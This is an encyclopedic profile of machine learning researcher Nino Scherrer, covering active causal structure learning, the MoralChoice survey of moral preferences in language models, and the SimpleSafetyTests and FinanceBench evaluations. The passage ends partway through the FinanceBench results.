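# Nino Scherrer: Career and Research on Causal Learning and Language Model Evaluation

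## Training at ETH Zurich and research on causal discovery

Nino Scherrer is a machine learning researcher at Google in Zurich. Scherrer's research covers causal discovery, which means inferring from data which variables cause others, and the evaluation of large language models. Scherrer's best-known paper is a 2023 survey of the moral beliefs encoded in such models, with Claudia Shi as joint first author.

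A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), usually with further training to follow instructions. An evaluation measures how a model behaves on a fixed set of inputs. Scherrer's early research was mostly on causality, and the work on LLMs and their evaluation came later. The dates below come from Scherrer's April 2024 CV, except for the last row, which comes from Scherrer's home page as of June 2024.

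| Dates | Degree or post | Place | Worked with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2015 – Sep 2019 | Bachelor's in computer science | ETH Zurich | – |
| Sep 2019 – Sep 2022 | Master's in computer science | ETH Zurich | – |
| Sep 2019 – Sep 2020 | Thesis student, then follow-up research (part-time) | ETH Zurich | Christian Federau |
| Apr – Oct 2021 | Thesis student | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen | Stefan Bauer |
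| Nov 2021 – May 2022 | Visiting researcher | Mila, Quebec's AI institute, Montreal | Yoshua Bengio, Nan Rosemary Ke |
| Jun – Aug 2022 | Visiting researcher | Vector Institute, Toronto | Animesh Garg |
| Oct 2022 – Jun 2023 | Visiting researcher | FAR AI (an AI safety research group) and Columbia University, New York | Claudia Shi, Amir Feder, David Blei |
| From Nov 2023 | Research scientist | Patronus AI (a company that tests LLMs), Zurich | – |
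| By Jun 2024 | Researcher | Google, Zurich | – |

Scherrer studied at ETH Zurich and also did thesis work and follow-up research there. Scherrer's CV lists no doctorate. Before university, Scherrer spent six years as a systems engineer at SFS Group, a company in Heerbrugg, Switzerland. Scherrer's first research at ETH was in medical imaging, and included building software that generates synthetic MR images of strokes and co-writing a 2020 journal paper on using synthetic images to train networks that find stroke lesions.

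Scherrer turned to causality while in Tübingen. Scherrer's page on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems website gives the thesis topic as active causal structure learning, under a collaboration between the institute and ETH. "Active" means the learner chooses its own experiments.

### Why an arrow can need an experiment

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows without cycles, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The direct causes of a variable are its parents, and its direct effects are its children. Given the graph, the joint probability of all the variables splits into one factor per variable:

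$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_i P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i)$$

Different causal graphs can produce exactly the same data. Suppose two genes, A and B, are each active in half of all cells, and their states match in 90% of cells. If A causes B, A is on or off with equal probability, and B copies it nine times out of ten. If B causes A, the roles are reversed. In either case, both genes are on in 45% of cells, both are off in 45%, and each mixed combination occurs in 5%, so observing more cells would not show which explanation is right. Graphs that observation alone cannot tell apart form a Markov equivalence class.

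An intervention (setting a variable from outside and observing how the others respond) shows which variable causes the other. When A is switched on in every cell, B will be active in 90% of cells if A causes B, but will stay at 50% if B causes A. In the formula, a "hard" intervention replaces the factor for the chosen variable so that it no longer depends on its parents, and leaves every other factor unchanged.

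When there are only two genes, an experiment on either one is enough to find the causal graph, but the choice of experiment matters when there are more variables. Three variables allow 25 acyclic graphs and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, and real interventions are often expensive and sometimes impossible or unethical.

### Choosing the next experiment

Scherrer, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2021) proposed active intervention targeting (AIT), a method for choosing interventions, in *Learning Neural Causal Models with Active Interventions*. The paper has ten authors, including Bauer, Ke, Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute. Scherrer (2021) completed an ETH master's thesis with the same title that November.

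AIT is an add-on to methods that learn a graph by gradient descent. The main host in the paper is DSDI (dependency structure discovery from interventions), a framework that Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2023) later published in a journal as *Neural Causal Structure Discovery from Interventions*. DSDI keeps a table with a number between 0 and 1 for every ordered pair of variables, the current probability that one directly causes the other. It also has a small neural network for each variable, which predicts that variable from its parents. Training alternates between two jobs. DSDI fits the networks to observational data, then checks sampled graphs against interventional data and shifts the table towards the graphs that fit. In the original version the interventions are random. With AIT, a round goes like this:

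1. Start from the table of arrow probabilities, which serves as the current belief over graphs.
2. Sample a set of candidate graphs from it. Tossing a coin for every arrow separately could create cycles, so the procedure first draws an ordering of the variables, favouring at each step a variable for which even the likeliest remaining cause has a low probability. It then tosses coins only for arrows that run forwards in that order.
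3. For every possible intervention, simulate data under every sampled graph, using the networks learned so far. Nobody has run a real experiment yet.
4. Score each intervention by how far the simulated data differ from graph to graph.
5. Carry out the intervention with the highest score, update the table with the real data, and begin again.

The score for intervention *k* is

$$D_k=\frac{\sum_i(\mu_i^k-\mu^k)^2}{\sum_i\sum_j(S_j^{k,i}-\mu_i^k)^2}$$

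where $S_j^{k,i}$ is the *j*-th simulated sample under graph *i*, $\mu_i^k$ is the mean for that graph and $\mu^k$ is the mean over all the graphs. The numerator measures variance between graphs and the denominator variance within them, on the pattern of the F-test in statistics. The division is there because noisy data and a small sample can push the graph means apart by accident. Before computing the score, the procedure sets the intervened variable to zero in all samples, so that its forced values do not count.

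In the gene example, suppose the sample contains one graph with A → B and one with B → A, and add a gene C that neither graph connects to anything. Switching A on gives B a mean of 0.9 if A causes B and 0.5 if B causes A. The overall mean is 0.7, so the numerator is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Switching C on leaves A and B at 0.5 in both graphs, so the numerator is zero. AIT would therefore intervene on A or B, which have the same score, rather than C.

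All this assumes a belief over graphs, and representing one is a problem in itself. Scherrer also contributed to a method for doing so, *Variational Causal Networks* (2021), again with Bauer and Bengio. According to the abstract on Mila's *Nino Scherrer* page, the method approximates the distribution over graphs with a model whose parameter count does not grow exponentially with the number of variables.

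Scherrer, Bilaniuk and colleagues tested AIT mainly on synthetic graphs of 15 variables. The random ones have roughly one, two or four arrows per variable. They measured errors with the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to reach the true graph. The "best older method" below is whichever of six established algorithms did best on that graph.

| True graph (15 variables) | Best older method | DSDI, random targets | DSDI with AIT |
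|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Collider | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Bidiagonal | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Jungle | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Full (105 arrows) | 60 | 24 | 7 |
| Random, sparse | 8.3 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Random, medium | 17.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Random, dense | 39.3 | 7.2 | 0.0 |

Much of the lead over the older algorithms comes from DSDI itself. What AIT adds is the step between the last two columns, and it grows with the density of the graph. On two standard benchmarks from outside the synthetic set AIT and random targeting tied, with 6 errors each on the Sachs protein-signalling data and none on Asia, a small medical network, though AIT got there with fewer samples. (Some researchers doubt the reference graph for Sachs, so 6 may be close to as good as it gets.)

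The paper shows the savings in experiments as learning curves and gives no single percentage. Under either policy, errors fall quickly until the learner has roughly isolated the Markov equivalence class, and more slowly after that. In this slower phase, random targeting takes a long time to settle the remaining directions and can get stuck on a wrong arrow, while AIT keeps selecting variables that help resolve them. AIT also performed better under noise. On dense ten-variable graphs, random targeting stopped reaching the true graph once more than 2% of values were flipped, while AIT still reached it above that level and was approaching it at 5%.

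AIT tends to select variables with many effects. On the tree-like jungle graph, the correlation between how often it selected a variable and the variable's number of children was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for random targeting. On dense random graphs, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.30. This makes sense because intervening on a variable already known to have no children yields only more observational data about the other variables.

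### A harder test for active targeting

The next paper in this line, *Trust Your ∇* (Olko, Zając and colleagues, 2022), presented a rival method called gradient-based intervention targeting (GIT). The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. Scherrer and Bauer are among its eight authors, and Scherrer's CV lists the role as advising the project.

GIT simulates each candidate intervention too, but it does not compare the graphs' predictions with one another. It feeds the simulated data to the host method's loss function $L$ and measures the gradient with respect to the graph parameters $\rho$, in other words how hard those data would push on the arrows:

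$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\rho L(X)\rVert$$

Here *X* is data simulated under intervention *i*. The largest push wins. The host in the main experiments was ENCO, another gradient-based method, and the tests covered twelve graphs (six synthetic ones with 25 variables, six from a public repository) at two data budgets, which makes 24 set-ups. Besides AIT and random targeting, Olko and colleagues ran CBED, a Bayesian method that looks for the intervention with the most expected information. They counted how often each method was the best or statistically level with the best:

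| Measure (24 set-ups) | AIT | CBED | Random | GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error averaged over the run | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Error at the end | 10 | 7 | 22 | 17 |

GIT learned fastest, and its advantage was clearest when data were scarce, appearing on 11 of 12 graphs at the smaller budget. Random targeting had the lowest final error, and AIT did worse than random targeting on both learning speed and final error. In another test, with 1,024 samples per intervention instead of 32, AIT had a higher average error than random targeting on all six synthetic graphs. On the jungle graph, for example, the average error was 22.3 for AIT, 19.9 for random targeting and 11.4 for GIT.

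This seems hard to reconcile with the 2021 results. Olko and colleagues suspect approximation errors and a mismatch between model and data. The host method and the size of the graphs also changed. The random baselines differed too, which probably matters as much. DSDI draws each target independently, so it can pick some variables repeatedly before it reaches others. Olko and colleagues' baseline picked every variable once, in random order, before repeating any, which makes it harder to beat. In the large-batch test, GIT itself ended up selecting every variable exactly once on every graph except the chain. So some of AIT's gain in 2021 may have come from covering all the variables, which Olko and colleagues' baseline does automatically. The safest reading is that AIT beats independent random draws under DSDI, but that this advantage may not carry over to another host method.

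The paper that introduced GIT notes that the method can favour highly connected variables because they produce large gradients, that it may use more interventions than the minimum, and that targeting methods in general seem to help less with continuous data. *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?* (2025) adds that the gradients are very noisy in the early rounds, when the graph estimate is still poor, so GIT can use its first experiments on variables with little influence. That paper proposes asking an LLM which variables to try.

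Research on the problem continues. *From Observation to Orientation* (2025) uses integer programming to select interventions and beats random baselines in simulation, though its guarantee of correctness assumes a perfect test of statistical independence. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) treats AIT as a forerunner of its own rule, which looks for experiments whose outcomes the remaining causal models predict differently. It also describes AIT as needing substantially fewer experiments than random targeting, which is a fair account of the 2021 paper but omits AIT's results against the rota.

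### What a causal graph is good for

At Mila, Scherrer turned to what a model gains from having the right causal graph. The graph gives a formula with one factor per variable. If a change in the world alters only one factor, a model built from the same factors should need updating only in that factor. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), a workshop paper Scherrer wrote with Goyal, Bauer, Bengio and Ke, tested this idea on synthetic data with 10 or 20 variables.

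The task is to predict each variable from the others after interventions that never occurred in training. Every model consists of small neural networks, one per variable, and the models differ only in which other variables each network receives as input and how it is trained. Two "monolithic" models use all the other variables; one is trained in the ordinary way and the other with MAML, a technique that optimises a model for quick adaptation. Three models use expert knowledge of the true graph to limit each network's inputs to the variable's parents, its children, or both. A sixth learns the parents from data.

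When training data were scarce, the models with the right structure predicted better than the monolithic models, and the gap was wider for sparse graphs and for larger graphs. However, the model that took both parents and children as inputs had the best average score, ahead of the purely causal model. On this measure, the abstract's claim that causal models outperform the rest when data are scarce is too strong.

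The average can hide large errors, as the example of the two genes shows. Suppose A causes B, and a model predicts A from B. It is right 90% of the time, and its average log loss (a penalty for confident mistakes, lower is better) is 0.33. If someone then sets B at random, B no longer carries any information about A, but the model still predicts with 90% confidence, and its loss rises to 1.20. A causal model does not use B to predict A, so its loss is 0.69 both before and after the intervention. Scherrer and colleagues found the same pattern when they broke the average into parts. Every model that used effects as predictors could fail badly on the parents of the intervened variable, while the causal models remained stable. The choice of model therefore depends on whether typical or worst-case performance matters more.

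They then let the models adapt to a few samples from the changed system. Structured models adapted considerably faster than monolithic ones, which tended to overfit, but the causal models were only slightly faster than the other structured ones. In the causal models, the updates stayed mostly within the network for the intervened variable, much as the theory predicts. The paper also introduces an adaptation rule that scales each network's update according to how badly that network fits the new data. The rule helped most when there were few samples.

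Causal models tend to adapt quickly, but not always. Le Priol and Bengio (2020) analyzed the two-variable case mathematically in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. The model with the correct causal direction has a large advantage when the intervention is on the cause, but the model with the direction reversed can sometimes adapt faster when the intervention is on the effect. The 2022 experiments extend the evidence to more variables, but only where the variables are known in advance, the graph has no cycles and the data are synthetic.

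### The tutorial and its survey

Ke and Bauer presented a tutorial on this area, *Causality and Deep Learning*, at ICML 2022, another of the main machine learning conferences. The official page names only the two of them as presenters, but Scherrer's home page lists a contribution to the tutorial. The reading list on ICML's site for the tutorial includes three papers that Scherrer co-wrote: the one on AIT, the one on generalization and *Variational Causal Networks*.

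Scherrer next planned a systematic survey, *Deep Learning for Causality: A Unifying Perspective on Neural Causal Structure Learning*, with Annadani, Bauer, Goyal, Ke and Bengio as co-authors. Scherrer's April 2024 CV lists it as in final preparation, and in June 2024 the home page still listed it as coming "soon". It seems never to have been published. Scherrer's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, did not list it on 24 January 2026, Mila's page does not list it, and searches for the title in December 2026 found no published version.

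## A survey of the moral beliefs encoded in language models

Scherrer's next project, which dates from the stay at FAR AI and Columbia, was a survey with language models as the respondents. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 LLMs 1,367 moral scenarios and asked which of two actions each would take. The paper lists Scherrer at FAR AI, joint first author Shi at both institutions, and Feder and Blei at Columbia. The paper was a spotlight poster at NeurIPS 2023.

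Earlier researchers had often given LLMs questionnaires written for people, in which respondents rate how much they agree with abstract principles. Such questions assume that the respondent has agency, and researchers disagree about whether LLMs do. Scherrer and colleagues instead used concrete situations that a user might ask an LLM for advice about.

### Building MoralChoice

The MoralChoice dataset follows ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's book *Common Morality* (2004). Five concern harm: do not kill, cause pain, disable, deprive of freedom or deprive of pleasure. Five concern trust: do not deceive, cheat, break promises or break the law, and do your duty. Each scenario has a short context and two possible actions, at least one of which should break a rule.

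GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote the low-ambiguity scenarios. The prompt gave it a rule and asked for situations in which anyone with common sense would choose action 1, such as when a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or accelerate. The researchers removed duplicates and nonsense from the 1,142 drafts. Three annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then judged whether action 1 was clearly better, and 687 scenarios passed by majority vote. All three annotators agreed on 90% of them.

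The researchers first wrote 100 high-ambiguity scenarios by hand, ten for each rule. In one, a friend with a gambling addiction is about to squander everything, and you can freeze the friend's account. They then gave text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, five of these scenarios at a time and instructed it to write more, adding a detail that made breaking the rule more attractive. They kept 680 of about 2,000 drafts.

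The roughly 100 annotators, 90% of them in the United States, also labelled which rules each action breaks. The researchers, not the annotators, judged whether the 680 scenarios were ambiguous. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) later reported in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* that the annotators agreed in 544 of the 680 scenarios that exactly one action breaks the rule behind the scenario. So most of the "ambiguous" scenarios are a choice between keeping a rule and breaking it for a good reason.

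The paper gives the size of the dataset as 1,767, but the correct total is 1,367 (687 plus 680). Later papers have copied the error.

### From answers to probabilities

An LLM returns text, which can differ each time, and many texts amount to the same choice ("A", "I would choose A"). The action likelihood adds up the probabilities of all the texts that express a given action:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c(a)}p(s\mid x)$$

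Here *x* is the question, *s* is a possible answer and *c(a)* is the set of answers that mean action *a*. Nobody can list every possible answer, and some companies do not reveal the probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues therefore sampled answers, used a set of rules to match each one to an action, and estimated each action's probability as its share of the answers.

Wording is the other difficulty, because an LLM may change its answer when the same question takes another form. The survey used three templates. One asks for A or B, one asks the model to repeat its preferred action word for word, and one asks whether it prefers the first action to the second, yes or no. Each template appears with the actions in both orders, which gives six question forms. The marginal action likelihood is the average over the six:

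$$\bar p(a)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6}p_z(a)$$

where $p_z(a)$ is the action likelihood under form *z*. The equal weights are a choice. Nobody knows how often real users phrase a question in each way, and Scherrer and colleagues point out that other weights could lead to other conclusions.

Entropy measures how uncertain the averaged choice is:

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_a \bar p(a)\log_2 \bar p(a)$$

Question-form consistency compares each form with the average:

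$$C=1-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6}\sum_a p_z(a)\log_2\frac{p_z(a)}{\bar p(a)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a form gives exactly the average answer and grows as its answer differs more from the average. A consistency of 1 means that wording does not affect the answer.

Suppose an invented model picks action 1 with frequencies 1.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 over the six forms. The mean is 0.8, and its entropy is about 0.72 bits. The six divergences are about 0.32, 0, 0.05, 0.04, 0 and 0.15. They average 0.09, so the consistency is about 0.91. The table compares this model with two other invented ones.

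| Invented model | Marginal action likelihood | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy within a form (bits) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards action 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Always picks the first option listed | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin every time | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two models score the same on the first two measures, though one follows a rigid rule about position and the other follows no rule. To distinguish such cases, the survey also reports the average entropy within a form. The entropy of the average equals the average entropy within a form plus (1 − consistency), as in 0.72 = 0.63 + 0.09.

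Scherrer and colleagues called a model certain if its entropy within a question form was below 0.7 bits, roughly that of an 80–20 split, and consistent if its consistency across forms was above 0.6. In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, a later post for FAR AI, Shi and Scherrer (2024) note that no model was both uncertain and inconsistent. These cut-offs make that combination impossible, because it would require at least 0.7 bits of entropy within forms and 0.4 bits of divergence between them, and the total for two options cannot exceed 1 bit.

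### What the 28 models did in 2023

The models came from seven developers and ranged in size from an 80-million-parameter model to GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. Sixteen were closed commercial models and twelve were open. Each answered every clear scenario 30 times and every ambiguous one 60 times, for a total of about 1.7 million answers. The tests ran in May and June 2023, so the results describe models from that period.

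In the clear cases, most models favoured the commonsense action. Only GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.1 did so in every one, and GPT-4 had an advantage because it had written these scenarios, prompted to make action 1 the obvious choice. The smallest models were much less certain. Three small OpenAI models changed their answers with the question template or the order of the options, while small models from Google and BigScience, an open research project, were fairly consistent but unsure however the question was asked.

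Some larger models also preferred the wrong action in a few clear cases, often about games. Eleven of the 28 models chose to fake a foul in a basketball match. Shi and Scherrer suspect that the training text contains many examples of people doing such things, since the offence is minor.

In the ambiguous cases, most models were close to an even split, but seven had an average entropy of 0.7 bits, which again corresponds to a split of about 80–20. For the models that were both certain and consistent, the researchers then correlated marginal action likelihoods across the scenarios. Four commercial models formed a cluster in which every pair had a correlation of at least 0.75: GPT-4, Claude 1.3, Claude Instant 1.1 and Google's PaLM 2. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in the other main group, which contained the open models and two commercial ones from AI21 Labs.

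All four models chose not to help a terminally ill mother end her life. But they also chose to restrict a whole country's movement to contain a deadly virus, and to take medicine for refugees against the authorities' orders, so they were evidently not just following Gert's rules.

Scherrer and colleagues suggest that the cause is training on human preferences, in which people (or another model) compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers use this training to make models helpful and safe, and the preferences it instils might carry over to questions with no agreed answer. The survey could not test this hypothesis directly, because a direct test would require two copies of one model that differ only in this training.

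The paper's evidence on the role of preference training is mixed. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had this kind of training and showed clear preferences, while its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had a simpler kind and did not. However, one of the seven models with clear preferences was Google's flan-t5-xl, an open model trained only on academic datasets. Google had also not said how it trained PaLM 2. The four models in the cluster share other traits, including large size and undisclosed training data, and any of these could contribute. The Decoder's *ChatGPT, Claude & Co share moral values* was less cautious, reporting that the researchers attributed the agreement to preference training.

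In their March 2024 post, Shi and Scherrer argue that developers and researchers should evaluate models for their moral views and tell users what those views are. Their reasons are that models can acquire moral views their developers never meant to encourage, and that it is hard to predict how a model will respond to a new situation.

### Are these beliefs?

The paper's title refers to beliefs, but its definitions cover only the probability of an answer to a question in a fixed format. Shi and Scherrer interpret high certainty together with high consistency as a sign that a model understands the question and has a fixed opinion. Six question forms are not enough to establish this, because a model could give the same answer in all six and a different one in a seventh, or halfway through a conversation. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They used three handwritten templates,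 all in English, and cleared the model's context before every question, whereas people usually consult an LLM over several turns. They also say that the scenarios lack variety and that real moral problems can be more complicated than a broken rule.

The forced choice is a more serious problem. Some commercial models declined to answer when asked directly, so the researchers added an instruction to give only the permitted answers and not to open with phrases such as "I cannot". A few models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2, still refused a noticeable share of the ambiguous questions. When a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, the researchers entered 0.5, which makes a firm refusal look the same as perfect indecision. The survey also doesn't let a model ask a question or suggest a third option, either of which may be the best response.

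In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) criticize the field more broadly, arguing that researchers should pay less attention to verdicts and more to the quality of the reasoning behind them. They reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of LLMs. All but one judged models by their verdicts, fewer than half asked for reasons, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

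They also object that nearly all the scenarios come with the morally relevant facts already picked out, which they liken to doing 99% of the work for the model. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), which the same three researchers wrote with two other colleagues, argues that such tests may greatly overestimate moral reasoning for this reason. MoralChoice uses this format. The context of a clear scenario averages 15 words, and hardly any of them are irrelevant.

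Snoswell and colleagues also argue that most hard moral questions have no single right answer against which to mark a model. This criticism applies less well to the survey, because the ambiguous half of MoralChoice has no answer key. They cite the survey among the papers that make consistency a central concern, but they want consistency across morally similar situations, and the survey measured it only across different wordings of the same situation.

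### Newer models and altered scenarios

Two studies from 2026 reuse the scenarios on newer models and change the text around the choice. The first, by Sauter and Schirmer, changes details that could matter morally. They started from the 544 ambiguous scenarios in which exactly one action breaks the rule, and had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each. One spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, another describes suffering vividly, and the third replaces a stranger with a relative or friend. In a scenario about killing a gang leader to save hostages, for example, the hostages become your family. A manual check left 302 base scenarios and 585 variations. In November 2025 they ran these on 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 2023 question forms and measures.

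On the base scenarios, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule, and for most developers, the newer models did so more strongly. Sauter and Schirmer contrast this with the uncertainty of the models tested in 2023. The comparison is only suggestive, because they used fewer than half of the original ambiguous scenarios, rewrote some of them and did not rerun the 2023 models.

Nearly every model moved towards breaking the rule when the context changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept the rules firmly at the start moved about as much as the others. These shifts are not necessarily a fault, because the added facts are often reasons to break the rule, and people shift too. In a companion survey of 132 people, mostly young Europeans, the average shift was 12 points for a personal relationship, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for explicit benefits. For most models, by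 contrast, explicit benefits had the largest effect.

A model's agreement with people on the base scenarios also poorly predicted its agreement with them on the shifts. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched the human answers on only 35% of the base scenarios, but its shifts followed the human ones fairly closely for two of the three variations.

The second study adds text that should make no difference. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories before each MoralChoice scenario, followed by the word "Later". A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work and an unpleasant one a foul smell. There were ten of each, and a parallel set of 30 images. They tested four models on the stories, using only the A/B template in both orders, and measured the probability of the action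 that keeps the rule. These are the averages for the clear scenarios:

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The abstract reports shifts of over 30%, but that figure comes from Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters. About 20 points of Llama's 30-point drop occur even with a neutral story, so most of the drop seems to come from having any long preamble (the stories average 941 characters, far longer than the scenarios). The unpleasant content accounts for the remaining 9 points or so. The emotional effect is clearer in Qwen3, since only the unpleasant stories lowered its score. GPT-4.1 is by far the strongest of the four models, and its score fell by about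 one point.

The effects were smaller in the ambiguous scenarios, at most about 5 points, and images had less influence than stories. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect in the clear scenarios but did not remove it.

These results are relevant to the proposal to tell users about a model's moral views. A report on GPT-4.1's views in the clear cases would have stayed accurate when an irrelevant story came first, but a similar report on Llama 3.2 would have been badly misleading. Neither study includes a model released in 2026.

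MoralChoice has also been used for training. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) added utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics reasoning to its 680 ambiguous scenarios and used them to train a small model to apply a chosen framework to new cases.

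## Tests of safety and financial question answering

Scherrer joined Patronus AI, a start-up that sells evaluations of LLMs, in November 2023. Scherrer's CV describes the job as finding ways to evaluate models on a large scale: building test sets automatically, automating red-teaming (attacking a model to find where it misbehaves) and measuring the uncertainty in evaluation results. Scherrer co-authored two tests released that month, SimpleSafetyTests and FinanceBench, both of which relied on people to mark the answers.

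A company that sells evaluations has a commercial interest in showing that models fail. Both tests found many failures, and Scherrer's CV links to coverage in CNBC, Fortune, VentureBeat and Computerworld. The commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to check which models and set-up produced each headline figure.

### SimpleSafetyTests

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 100 short English requests that nearly any LLM should refuse. There are 20 in each of five harm areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal and highly regulated items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Half are questions and half are commands. One author drafted the requests, the others revised them over several rounds, and at least three people checked each final version. The requests are blunt and contain no tricks, so failing any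 of them is a bad sign, but a model that passes them all may still be unsafe.

The researchers gave the requests to 15 models, 11 open and 4 closed, with and without a short safety instruction. The instruction told the model to be careful and truthful and to avoid harmful content. Three trained annotators labeled each of the 3,000 answers as unsafe or not, and the majority label was final. All three agreed on 92% of the answers. Garbled or uselessly vague replies usually counted as not unsafe, so a weak model could pass because it failed to give a usable answer.

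Overall, 20% of the answers were unsafe. The share was 25% without the safety instruction and 16% with it. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Unsafe, no instruction | Unsafe, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% |
| Command (Cohere) | 10% | 1% |
| Zephyr-β (7B) | 36% | 17% |
| Mistral (7B) | 49% | 10% |
| Wizard-Mega (13B) | 50% | 15% |
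| Dolly v2 (12B) | 69% | 73% |

The 20% average depends heavily on the choice of models. Closed models gave unsafe answers 2% of the time and open ones 27%, and many of the open ones had no safeguards. The instruction's effect is also hard to generalize. Its text came from Mistral's documentation, which may be why it worked so well on Mistral and on Zephyr, a Mistral derivative.

Marking 3,000 answers by hand is slow, so the researchers also tried five automatic filters. GPT-4 with a purpose-written prompt did best, agreeing with the annotators on 89% of answers. Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting toxic text, agreed on 72% and caught only 18% of the unsafe answers. Because 80% of the answers were safe, a filter that labeled every answer safe would have had a higher agreement rate than Perspective.

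These figures are now out of date, as the researchers ran the open models in November 2023 and the closed ones in January 2024. Later in 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues included the test as a lower bound in Stanford's suite of safety evaluations, described in *HELM Safety* (2024), and saw signs that it was becoming too easy for the best models. On the suite's scale, where 1 is best, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 0.97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.92 for Grok-4, the lowest of the six models with scores. (HELM uses ratings from AI judges, so 0.92 does not mean exactly 8% unsafe answers.) The Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page has results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading models.

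Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) came to the same conclusion in *Beyond Simulations*. They tested seven systems, including three GPT-5 models and their own company's mental-health chatbot, on two of the five harm areas, and all seven responded appropriately in nearly every case. They contrast this with an earlier 89% for GPT-4, but that figure measures GPT-4's accuracy as a filter. When GPT-4 answered the requests itself, it gave one unsafe answer in 200.

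Scherrer also co-wrote, with many others, a larger safety test from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) presented a trial version in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. It had 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories, and they warned against using it to judge real systems. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on its replacement, AILuminate (v1.0), to fix flaws that could have given users a false sense of safety.

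### FinanceBench

The second test, *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), measures competence with 10,231 questions about 40 companies publicly traded in the United States, using filings from 2015 to 2023. Each question comes with an answer, the supporting passage and its page number. The six authors appear in alphabetical order, and Scherrer's CV lists them as equal contributors.

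The questions come from three sources. Twenty-five standard questions, such as whether the company paid a dividend in the last year, account for 925 entries. Annotators with a background in finance wrote another 1,323 about particular companies. A program generated the remaining 7,983 from templates and from figures that two annotators had copied out of the financial statements.

For the evaluation, Islam and colleagues drew 50 questions from each source. They ran 16 combinations of model and set-up on these 150 questions, and a member of the research team marked each of the 2,400 answers as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. The set-ups differ in how the model gets the documents:

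- **Closed book:** the model sees only the question.
- **Shared store:** software splits all 360 filings into passages and retrieves those that best match the question.
- **Single store:** the same, but the software searches only the relevant filing.
- **Long context:** the prompt includes the relevant filing, cut short if it is too long.
- **Oracle:** the prompt includes only the pages that contain the evidence.

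| Set-up | Model | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | GPT-4-Turbo | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| Shared store | Llama 2 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Shared store | GPT-4-Turbo | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Single store | Llama 2 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| Single store | GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Long context | Claude 2 | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| Long context | GPT-4-Turbo | 79% | 17% | 4% |
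| Oracle | GPT-4-Turbo | 85% | 15% | 0% |

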